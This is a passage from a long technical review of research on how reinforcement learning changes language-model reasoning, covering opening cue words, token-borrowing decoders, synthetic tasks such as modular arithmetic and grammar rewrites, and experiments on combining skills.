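| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, AMC 2023 | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |

On all three tests, giving Qwen3-14B the cue worked about as well as training it. For Olmo, the cue closed the whole gap between the base and trained models on MATH-500, but only about half the gap on AIME 2024.

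### What training changed on these problems

The researchers also compared the base and trained models' next-token predictions at each position in the same text, to find which part of the response reinforcement learning had changed. The predictions differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that. Training had raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 14% to 65%, and that of Qwen3-14B's cue from 4% to 58%.

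In a further experiment, one Olmo model wrote the opening and the other wrote the rest. When the base model continued the trained model's opening, it scored 77.7% on MATH-500, slightly above the 75.1% the trained model scored on its own. When the trained model continued the base model's opening, it scored 43.7%, compared with 41.7% for the base model on its own.

The first result is more informative because it shows that the base model could continue from a good opening without further input from the trained model. The second is harder to interpret because the "opening" ran until two tokens after the first blank line. The base model often wrote a bare answer straight away, so in some responses the answer may already have been written before the trained model took over.

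This kind of learning can depend closely on the prompt. After training with GRPO, a larger model, Olmo-3-32B, scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the training prompt but 54.3% with a different one. Adding a blank line and "Okay" after the second prompt raised that score to 92.4%. The model had learned to start its responses well after the training prompt, but this mostly did not carry over to the other prompt.

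The cue also made Olmo-3-7B's responses longer, from 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on average, but length alone doesn't explain the gain. Ten openings made from random tokens also lengthened the responses, and they scored between 27% and 47%. Some of the 20 candidate openings led to responses about twice as long as those with "Okay", but did worse than no cue. The researchers also cut cued and uncued responses off at the same length, and the cued ones were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

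The cue helps only when it comes early. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave an accuracy of 69–71%. Inserting it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs gave 23–30%, less than the 38% the model reached without it. By then the response has probably taken on another style that one word no longer changes.

### Making "chicken" a reasoning cue

The effect of "Okay" may come from Olmo's mid-training data, where the word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the last checkpoint of ordinary pretraining and trained it on altered copies of a 10-billion-token version of the mid-training mix. In one copy, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In another, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. They kept the order of the documents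 and all the training settings the same.

| Mid-training text | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Same, with "Question:" replaced by "Okay," | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

These are scores on MATH-500, with each word placed after a full stop and a blank line. With the original text, "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. With the edited text, the model solved the given problem, though it still wrote about chickens as birds and food elsewhere. In the last version, "Okay" made the model write a new question, which explains the score of almost zero.

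The scores are low because this training used a tenth of the usual mid-training data. When the researchers made the first replacement in the full 100-billion-token mix, the model scored 76.9% with "Chicken" and 75.1% with "Okay". The pattern also appeared in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from another developer. A similar replacement worked for instructions in the prompt. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, the model scored 16.5% on MATH-500 with the instruction "Think duck duck goose", up from 6.4%, and 14.9% with "Think step by step".

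So a word can trigger a particular style of reasoning because of the text that appeared with it in training, regardless of what the word means. But "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data. With the original data, "Hmm" worked nearly as well as "Okay", even though it opens just 13 of about 149,000 traces. The model must have learned something about these words before mid-training, or treated them as similar to words in the mid-training data.

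The edit also left the reasoning traces in the data and changed only their words. It therefore shows how a model learns which word begins a trace, but not where the model learned to reason.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

On harder problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the opening accounts for much less. Their *What RL Brings to Reasoning* mainly studies Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested both on the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per response. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generated text and measured how much of that gain each change recovered:

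> recovery = (accuracy with the change − base accuracy) ÷ (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

The trained model usually began "Alright, I have this problem", so the researchers first made the base model start with "Alright". They also built a decoder that runs both models side by side. At each step, it compares the two models' most likely next tokens, given the text so far. If the tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the decoder inserts the trained model's token, and both models continue from there.

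Suppose the base model is about to try "30 + 25" in Countdown, while the trained model's most likely next token is "I", the start of "I need to make 8". The program inserts "I", and the base model may then write the rest of the sentence by itself.

| What the base model was made to do | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
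| Start with "Alright", then use its own most likely token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |

(The 17% and 51% are calculated from the published accuracies.) The program took about 4% of the tokens from the trained model. All its responses began with "Alright", so the difference of 5.2 percentage points between the first and last rows comes from choices after the opening. Most of this extra gain depends on the trained model's choice of token, since using the base model's own most likely token at the same places (third row) helped much less.

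The 35% is approximate. Adding "I" should have made little difference, since the trained model writes it anyway, but it halved the recovery. The base model's accuracy also varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. In 43% of the decoder's responses, the base model's most likely first token was "Assistant", apparently a continuation of the prompt's chat format, so part of the benefit of "Alright" may have come from getting the model to start an answer.

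The 4% is a larger intervention than it may sound, because it puts roughly 250 of the trained model's tokens in each response, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Responses grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly the trained model's 6,500. At the other 96% of positions, both models preferred the same token, so the trained model would often have written the same text there. The result shows that the base model can write most of a successful solution, but with the trained model determining at every step whether to intervene.

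The same decoder recovered 87% to 107% of the gain on MATH-500 for three model pairs, including one based on Llama-3.2-3B. It also solved more AIME problems than the trained model when each had 256 attempts, so the trained model's choices were useful even without its narrower range of responses.

### Why "Wait" and more probable text don't help

If the later choices matter, a simple rule might be able to imitate them. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, and the base model 0.3 times. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the base model write "Wait" whenever it was about to start a new heading straight after a formula. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In another test, they inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. None of the 282 responses with six or more insertions was correct.

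A forced "Wait" interrupts good reasoning as well as bad. In one of the successful borrowed cases, by contrast, "Wait" came where a check was needed. The problem asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation. The response found 51 pairs in one family of solutions and 67 in another, and added them to get 118. The base model would most likely have started a new heading at that point, but the trained model supplied "Wait". The response then checked whether any pair belonged to both families, found one, and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of that check, but on its own it failed this problem in all 16 attempts.

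The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where the two models differ. The researchers marked the 10% of positions where the models' predictions differed most. In random pairs of one marked and one unmarked position, the base model was less certain at the marked one about 95% of the time. It is therefore fairly easy to find the places where training changed the model without using the trained model, but difficult to know what to write there.

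Another idea is that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's most probable responses even more probable. *Power sampling*, which Karan and Du proposed in 2025, does this directly. It raises the probability of each complete response to a power, in this case the fourth, and rescales the results, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. No program can list every possible response, so the method writes a response in blocks, proposes changes to them, and tends to keep changes that make the text more probable.

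On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%. On AIME 2025, power sampling did better than ordinary sampling, but only about as well as taking the most likely token each time. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition roughly doubled, to 13.1%.

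Repeated text is highly predictable, which may be why a method that favours probable text produces more of it. Reinforcement learning favours correct responses, however probable they were initially. The most probable responses are often correct on easy problems but usually wrong on AIME, where nine in ten of the base model's responses were wrong. The experiment used one power and one length limit, so other settings might do better.

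### Why one opening explains so much in one study and so little in the other

Problem difficulty explains part of the disagreement. For Olmo-3-7B, the cue recovered all of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, about 80% on AMC 2023 and about half on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Base, the model in the other study. On MATH-500, the opening "To determine" raised its accuracy from 54.9% to 71.5%, about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised it to 75.4%. Zhang and colleagues tried their opening only on AIME. Getting the model to start working through a problem may be almost enough when the problem is easy, but a harder solution can go wrong at more points.

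But difficulty can't explain the result for Qwen3-14B, where the cue did as well as training even on AIME 2024. The amount of training may matter here. Wang and colleagues trained that model themselves on MATH for 300 steps of 512 responses each, or about 154,000 responses in total. They limited each response to 4,096 tokens and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The other group's Qwen3-4B model learned from about 471,000 responses, on a different set of problems. A short run on fairly easy problems could teach a model little beyond how to start well, which would explain why the cue matched training.

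The two groups also trained very different models from the same Qwen3-4B-Base. In one run, training raised the share of responses opening with "To" from 20% to 58%, and almost none of the trained model's MATH-500 responses contained phrases associated with backtracking. In the other, the model came to open with "Alright" and wrote "Wait" several times per response on AIME. The AIME problems are harder, which probably explains some of the extra backtracking. Even so, the base model could evidently begin in several ways, and the training conditions seem to have determined which became dominant. This resembles the earlier explanation for why priming helps, which is that a model's initial habits affect the method it ends up with after training.

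The baselines also differ: before any training or cue, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.1% on MATH-500 with one group's prompt and 54.9% with the other's. An opening word has more room to raise the score when the prompt suits the base model poorly.

The measurements of where the models differ do not contradict each other either. The trained model can differ little from the base model on average and still choose differently at a few hundred positions. Whether those choices matter depends on the problem, and the two groups tested that on different problems. Repeating the exchange of openings on AIME, with models trained for longer, would be a more direct comparison. If the base model also matched the trained model there when given the trained model's opening, the later choices would matter much less than the 120-problem results suggest.

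### Steering a base model from the inside

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), work on the model's internal state, whereas the previous two methods work on the text. They first use sparse autoencoders to sort the reasoning of trained models into categories that aren't fixed in advance. For each category, they then find a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added to its internal state.

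The base model then writes the response, while information from the trained model determines which vector to apply and when. If the steered base model does nearly as well as the trained one, the method has reproduced most of what training added. The researchers call this constructive model diffing because they build and test the difference between the two models, while other methods only describe it.

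They found that recovery differed greatly between models trained with reinforcement learning and models trained on another model's traces, and concluded that the two kinds of training teach different things. In their view, which the title summarizes, the base model can already carry out the steps, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to use them.

The results with borrowed tokens fit this view, and so does the failure of the rules for inserting "Wait". But in both sets of experiments, a trained model helps determine when the base model should do something different. The experiments support the claim that the base model has the parts of the behaviour. A model that can check for overlaps but doesn't do so at the right time still lacks an ability it needs to solve the problem, and adding that ability is closer to composition than to making an existing procedure more frequent.

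### Whether any of this is subgoal setting

The two studies of openings and borrowed tokens did not classify their results as subgoal setting. Zhang and colleagues sorted 9,099 borrowed tokens from 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% were ordinary content words, many of them changes of wording. Headings made up 2.0%, and openings and pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up 2.1%. They had no category for goals or plans. Such a category would be hard to define for single tokens, because a borrowed "I" or "we" can begin a subgoal or almost any other kind of statement. To count subgoals, researchers would have to label the sentences that follow the borrowed tokens.

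Wang and colleagues come closer, because they searched whole responses for seven kinds of phrase. Their "Plan" search covers wording such as "I need to", "we need to" and "let's find", so it would match "I need to make 8" but also "I need to be careful". On MATH-500, it matched 65% of Olmo-3-7B's responses without a cue, 99% with the cue and 97% after reinforcement learning. These figures are weak evidence of explicit intermediate targets, because the search already matches two-thirds of ordinary responses and longer responses have more chances to match.

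Another search, called "Decompose", looks for lines that begin with "Step 1", a number or "Case 1". The researchers don't report its results separately, only how many of the seven searches matched on average. Subtracting the known rates from that average shows that more than half of Qwen3-14B's responses contained such lines, both with the cue and after training. For the base model without a cue, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about a third, so it doesn't show whether the cue or training made these lines more common. Numbered lines also don't necessarily state a target.

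Comparing different openings is more revealing. The table shows results for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500.

| Opening word | Accuracy | Median length | Planning phrases | Checking phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 41.5% | 740 tokens | 65% | 49% |
| "Okay" | 76.9% | 1,488 tokens | 100% | 97% |
| "To" | 56.7% | 368 tokens | 76% | 5% |
| "Problem" | 6.3% | 722 tokens | 82% | 16% |

The cue "To" produces something like a textbook solution. In one example, the model writes "First, we need to find" and later "Next, we substitute". The model rarely checks its work in these responses, but they are more accurate than uncued responses and half as long. Olmo can therefore produce planning language with very little verification. This is consistent with the training curves, in which planning language and verification grew in different models.

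"Problem" shows that planning language can have little value. In the researchers' example, the response restates the question and lists three steps, the first of which is to compute g(16), but never carries them out. A classifier that counts stated steps would still find several subgoals in this response.

### Reasoning traces in mid-training data

A cue can show that a base model already had a behaviour before its own reinforcement learning, but not that the model learned it from human writing. Olmo's mid-training data contains traces from other reasoning models, including QwQ, which had itself undergone reinforcement learning. When Olmo writes "Okay" and then checks its work, it may be repeating a habit that reinforcement learning strengthened in another model. The cue would still have elicited a behaviour Olmo already had, but the experiment wouldn't explain how that behaviour first arose.

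Some evidence suggests that the traces aren't the only source. The cue already raised accuracy at the end of Olmo's ordinary pretraining, before mid-training began, and the gain grew during mid-training. In earlier experiments, partly pretrained OLMo-2 models could sometimes correct a planted mistake after the word "Wait". However, ordinary pretraining uses recent web pages, some of which may contain text written by language models.

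The SmolLM3 experiments varied the amount of trace data. They started from a checkpoint that had not yet been trained on the developer's reasoning traces and continued training for 2 billion tokens. When traces made up 0.55% of the training text, the model scored 19.3% on MATH-500 with the cue "Okay" and 5.4% without it. When traces made up 10%, the scores were 25.1% and 9.5%. The larger share improved both scores, but the cue added almost as much with the smaller share, 13.9 points compared with 15.6. Training a version on the same mix without traces would show whether the cue's effect depends on them.

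By contrast, with the prompt that worked for Olmo, 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses contained no answer that the grading program could find, and no opening the researchers tried raised its accuracy above 2%. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 18.7%, and each cue lowered the score slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference between models could reflect the reasoning data in their training. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and the researchers tried only a few openings on Llama.

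Reinforcement learning may still have something to build on when researchers fail to find a cue, since the same Llama model improved considerably in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues.

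## Synthetic tasks in which every available strategy is known

Failing to find a cue that elicits a behaviour can't show that a base model lacks it, because nobody can list everything in an ordinary model's pretraining data. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a task and teaching it to the model themselves. They then know which methods the model has seen for that task, and a program can check every step the model writes. If the model uses a valid new method after reinforcement learning, it didn't copy that method from the examples.

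Researchers have the most experimental control when they also pretrain the model from scratch, because a model that starts from ordinary pretraining may already have learned useful behaviors.

### One method or two

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (June 2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11, in which counting starts again at 0 after 10. Each problem replaces the numbers with its own symbols, which makes it harder for the model to rely on methods from its earlier training.

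An *evaluation* problem is to find the result of applying a series of operations to a given starting number. An *inversion* problem is to find the starting number, given the operations and the result. For example, leaving out the symbols, one inversion problem is to find the number that gives 5 when you add 3 and then multiply by 4.

*Backward reasoning* undoes the operations, starting with the last. Dividing 5 by 4 gives 4, because 4 × 4 is 16, which equals 5 modulo 11. Subtracting 3 leaves 1. *Forward reasoning* applies the operations in order to an unknown x, which gives 4x + 12, or 4x + 1 modulo 11. Solving 4x + 1 = 5 then gives x = 1. Backward reasoning is easier here because it uses only known numbers, but forward reasoning is easier on evaluation problems.

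In inversion problems, the solver knows the result and must find the starting number, so backward reasoning differs from backward chaining. Neither method requires the solver to state a subgoal.

The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five operations. The solutions used only forward reasoning for one version, only backward reasoning for another, and a method chosen at random for each problem for the third. All three scored about 80% on new problems of the same length. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems of six to nine operations, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems before and after GRPO.

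| Methods in the fine-tuning examples | Evaluation | Inversion | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The models with one method stalled at about 60% and 50% accuracy. They mastered the problems that suited their method, but on the others they barely beat guessing, which is right one time in 11. The model with both methods passed 95% in all three runs because it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion.

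Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this *strategy selection* and distinguish it from *strategy improvement*, in which the model gets better at carrying out a method. Selection took about 40 training steps, while improvement continued long afterwards.

They consider selection the main source of the gain, but the two changes depend on each other. If the model with both methods had learned to choose the right one but had not improved at either, the other two models' starting scores suggest that it would have reached about 68%. If it had perfected both methods but kept choosing at random, it would have reached only about 54%.

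Improvement also required training on harder problems. When the researchers applied GRPO to problems of only two to five operations, the model with both methods rose to 60.0% on the longer problems, mostly by choosing better between the methods, and the other two models got slightly worse.

Selection can also make a method more common even when the model has no general preference for it. When 90% of the GRPO problems were evaluation problems, forward reasoning grew to about 90% of responses. Similarly, a model could use more and more subgoals during training because it learns that subgoals suit its training problems.

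No new method appeared in these experiments. The model trained only on forward solutions never discovered backward reasoning, although using it would have raised the model's score by about 40 percentage points. But after 20 passes through those solutions, the model may have made very few other kinds of attempt that reinforcement learning could reward.

### Shortcuts that nobody demonstrated

Abdulsalam and colleagues got a different result with an artificial grammar they published in July 2026. Each rule in the grammar lets a letter expand into a string of letters, or the string contract back into the letter. In one example, *q* expands to *nd*, *s* to *iq*, and *a* to *qs*.

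The researchers pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of such rewrites, one rule at a time. They then used GRPO to train it to contract long strings to a single letter. With one rule per step, the solution for *ndiq* is:

> ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The model could also combine steps. In a *macro contraction*, such as *qiq* → *a*, one rewrite replaces several successive ones. In a *parallel contraction*, such as *ndiq* → *qs*, one rewrite applies separate rules at once. Pretraining contained neither kind.

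Responses could have at most 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution with one rule per step fits within that limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps too long, and so on up to level 5. The reward required only the right format and final letter, so a model could also earn it with invalid rewrites.

The base model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved 10 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5, the two hardest. After GRPO, the model solved problems at both of those levels within 16 attempts. It had been trained only on levels 1 to 3, so something it learned there also worked on harder problems.

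The base model scored zero partly because of the token limit. With more tokens, it might have solved some of those problems one rule at a time. The experiment shows that training gave the model a shorter way to reach answers, but not that the problems were unsolvable under all conditions before training.

At first, training mainly made the model better at applying single rules. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps at about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions appeared later. The model discovered new macros most often around iteration 10,000. By the end it was mostly reusing macros it had found earlier, which is better evidence of a learned procedure than occasional lucky shortcuts would be.

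The first shortcuts probably began as slips that GRPO then reinforced because they were useful. During training, the model chose each token from the five it ranked most likely, so it could never write a shortcut that contained a lower-ranked token.

Rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts raised scores faster than GRPO at first, then levelled off. It also produced macros, but with many more invalid rewrites. GRPO kept invalid rewrites rare, as the feature-level formula predicts, so its advantage did not come from trying more shortcuts.

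These macros are the clearest case so far of outcome rewards producing a procedure that the starting model did not reliably have. But the new procedure is not subgoal setting. A model that writes *qiq* → a no longer writes the intermediate result *qs*, so its trace shows less of the decomposition than before. The token limit favored shorter solutions, and naming a target would have used tokens.

### What pretraining had to contain

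Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data. The program that generated the chains chose each step at random from the available rewrites, and the researchers could give contractions extra weight. With three expansions and one contraction available, the program chose the contraction one time in four when the weights were equal, and four times in seven when contractions had a weight of 4.

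With a low weight, the model never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions during GRPO. With higher weights, it developed them earlier and used them more. But a higher weight makes contractions both more common and more likely to follow one another.

To separate these effects, the researchers made a version of the data with about as many contractions as the weight-2 data, but fewer in a row. A model trained on it did little better than one trained with equal weights. Besides learning the individual rules, the model therefore needed examples in which contractions followed one another, although none showed how to merge them.

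### The same test in a language model

A macro in the grammar is always the same string of letters, so the model could have memorized the useful ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, in which gates combine true and false values. An *xor* gate, for example, outputs true only when its two inputs differ, so "B xor B" is always false and "A xor (B xor B)" always equals A. A model can simplify this expression one gate at a time or remove both gates in a single step.

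Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included such rules, so the researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens. They fine-tuned the model on removing single gates and then applied GRPO, rewarding only the final answer and allowing up to 128 tokens.

The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits for which a gate-by-gate solution was short enough. It rarely solved circuits that needed compressed steps, even with 1,024 attempts per circuit. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. A program confirmed that every step in the successful solutions was valid.

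The trained model learned more than the exact strings in its training problems. Those problems required two shortcuts, and the model applied them on all 42 test circuits where they fitted, although the variable names were new. It also correctly applied a related shortcut, "A or (B xor B)" = A, on seven of nine circuits, although no training problem had required it.

The model never used a fourth shortcut, "(A and B) or A" = A, on any of the 11 circuits where it would have worked. Unlike the other three, this shortcut doesn't remove a part that is always true or always false. Training never required it, so the result shows a limit on how far the other shortcuts carried over, but leaves open whether GRPO could have taught this one directly.

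### Whether training can teach a model to combine skills

The strongest disagreement among these studies is about composition. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that change strings. To use an invented example, one function might reverse a word and another double its last letter, so applying them in turn would change "cat" to "tac" and then to "tacc". After the model had learned the functions separately, reinforcement learning on combinations taught it to handle new ones, including some of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task whose individual skills the model already knew.

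According to Yuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on single functions alone made the model excellent at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported the same contrast on data structures, such as lists and search trees. A single-skill problem might require inserting one number into a list, while a combined problem might require an insertion, a deletion and another insertion. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on combined problems improved its performance on both kinds, but training it on single-skill problems did not reliably help with combined ones. Results were similar for two other instruction-tuned models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

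Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to teach their model to solve several problems in a row, using each answer in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped considerably if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Otherwise, the model didn't improve, although it could solve each part. They conclude that reinforcement learning does not teach composition from scratch.

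| Study | Earlier fine-tuning on the task | Reinforcement learning | Result on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | No success |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Simple combinations | Success, including on longer combinations |
| He and colleagues | None | Single operations | Little or no gain |
| He and colleagues | None | Sequences of operations | Large gain |
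| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems | Problems with three to five parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single and two-part problems | Problems with three to five parts | Large gain |

The findings of the first and third studies are therefore closer to those of He and colleagues on the value of combined practice than they first appear. The conflict is over whether the model must have seen some combinations before reinforcement learning begins.

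The model that failed may have done so because its first step was too large. It had to start with at least three parts, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that even simple combinations were enough. Each extra part makes a complete success rarer, as in the earlier five-step example. Lucky guesses add to the problem because there are only 11 possible answers. If a model guesses every time, about half of all groups of eight responses contain a correct one, and GRPO then reinforces whatever that response happened to include.

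The earlier fine-tuning may also have interfered. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on their examples 20 times over, and in one condition every example ended after a single problem, which could have taught the model to stop there. The models that He and colleagues used had no such fine-tuning and could still draw on whatever they already knew about following several instructions. Abdulsalam and colleagues make a similar point about the string functions, that a large pretrained model may already know some patterns of composition, which training would then only amplify.

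The failed run also used only 1,024 different prompts, while the data released on Hugging Face for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* includes 500,000 for each of two levels. The problems join their parts differently too. A string function works directly on the previous result, but in the modular arithmetic, the previous answer may become the number to add in the next problem, in which case the model has to keep track of the answer's role as well as its value.

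The most useful test would be to start reinforcement learning with two-part problems and include none in the fine-tuning. If the model then learned to combine parts, the failure would have come from starting reinforcement learning with problems that were too hard.

Other experiments support combined practice but do not settle the dispute. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B learned separate skills through fine-tuning, then practised combinations with reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on a zero-shot test, compared with 10.5% for a version fine-tuned directly on combinations.

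*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) starts from a model fine-tuned on chains of three functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised its accuracy on chains of four from 4.8% to 14.8%, while the same amount of training on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. The model had already been trained on combinations of functions, so the result doesn't show how it would have first learned to combine them.

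### Why separate skills don't add up

Small errors accumulate over many steps. He and colleagues prove that the chance of failing a combined problem is at most the error rate on single operations multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor grows when the combined problem leads to situations that were rare in single-operation practice.

A model that has practised insertions and deletions separately may rarely have seen a list that earlier changes have left in an unusual state. He et al. found that practice on single operations helped little as the number of switches between insertion and deletion grew.

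The contrast was sharpest on problems in which the model has to solve several parts separately and then combine the results. Every version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct handled single steps easily, but the version trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero accuracy on larger combined problems. Accumulated errors can't easily explain this, since a model that gets 99% of steps right should complete 60 in a row more than half the time. The model probably had trouble finding and combining earlier results. Training on combined problems helped a great deal, although accuracy still fell steeply as the problems grew.

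These merging problems resemble planned decomposition more than a simple chain does, because the model has to keep track of one part while it works on another. But He and colleagues measured final answers, so their results don't show whether the successful model named those parts in advance.

Some separately learned skills combine well. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. On combinations it had not practised, such as a box that both moves and rotates, the share of its programs that were fully correct rose from almost none to 60–70%. In *OMEGA*, by contrast, mathematical skills mostly failed to combine. The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of task. Parts of a program can often be placed side by side, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect two methods. That idea is sometimes the choice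 of a subgoal, so choosing subgoals may be harder to learn than the skills they connect.

### When one style takes over

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary school-level word problems but controlled all the pretraining data. That data combined mathematical text and code with three collections of worked answers. TinyGSM contains short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1 contains code in another format, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains explanations in ordinary language. The formats differ enough that a program can identify which one a model is imitating.

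During reinforcement learning with PPO, a 150-million-parameter model shifted to writing almost only TinyGSM-style programs within the first pass through the training questions. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same mixture came to answer mostly in ordinary language, although that was its least common format at the start.

TinyGSM solutions are written in code, usually without extra comments. A classifier may therefore find more subgoals in the output of a larger model that explains its steps than in that of a smaller model that writes code, even when both divide the problem in the same way.

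Training usually made the most accurate style dominant, but not always. In one run, 62% of a model's answers initially looked like OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% like TinyGSM, and training shifted the model to the more accurate TinyGSM style. The researchers then pretrained a new model on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data. It started with a similar mix of styles, and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but training shifted the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 style and its accuracy fell.

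The simple feature-level account predicts the opposite, at least if TinyGSM answers were also more accurate on each individual problem. That account leaves out much of how training updates a network's weights, and Zhao and colleagues treat the result as a failure of training. So a habit can survive reinforcement learning without being the most useful one available.

A model may keep several styles when each suits different problems, as it did in the modular arithmetic, but the outcome there depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times higher, the model that knew both methods scored only 51–54% in three of the four settings that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried. A model with one method scores about the same, so the model that knew both may have settled on one for every problem.

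### Problems just beyond the model's reach

The difficulty of the training problems can determine whether reinforcement learning appears to amplify existing abilities or extend them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* tests this with 100-million-parameter models pretrained on word problems that need 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. A program compared every step with the correct solution, so a correct final answer reached through wrong steps did not count.

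On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the models were trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. The gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not produce the same improvement.

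The researchers argue that this reconciles the studies that find only amplification with those that find new abilities. Standard mathematics tests resemble much of large models' pretraining data, while many synthetic tasks don't. This difference probably explains part of the disagreement, though tests of large models also differ in their sampling limits and in how they account for lucky guesses.

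They also varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple examples of a second kind of story problem, with a different setting but the same underlying arithmetic. When these examples made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to the new setting. With 1%, the model learned to solve even problems of 20 operations. That 1% is still a lot of text, 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens.

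*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) finds both kinds of change within the same chess models. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A response earned the reward only if every move was right.

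On easy puzzles, training mainly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These opposite effects can leave pass@k almost unchanged even when the model's choices change a great deal.

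A move just under the 5% threshold is not new, because the model would probably find it within a few dozen attempts. But a puzzle may need several such moves in a row, so making each one more likely can enable the model to find a complete solution.

Shen and colleagues also examined the continuations that two of the smaller models wrote before moving. Training led these models to consider more alternatives and better moves, but not to look further ahead. They still struggled with lines of more than five moves. A human player might organize a longer line around a subgoal, such as driving a defender away first. Because these models wrote only chess moves, they could follow such a plan but could not state it.

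## Which decompositions are learned, and in what order

Counting stated subgoals would miss any plan the chess models followed. The expression trees that Park and colleagues derive from Countdown answers avoid this problem because they don't depend on the wording of the trace.

### Subtasks as branches of a tree

One way to make 24 from 2, 4, 6 and 7 is (2 + 6) × (7 − 4). The only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which works because the bracket equals 1/3. As trees, the two answers look like this:

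```
       ×                 ÷
     /   \              / \
    +     −            8   −
   / \   / \              / \
  2   6 7   4            3   ÷
                            / \
                           8   3
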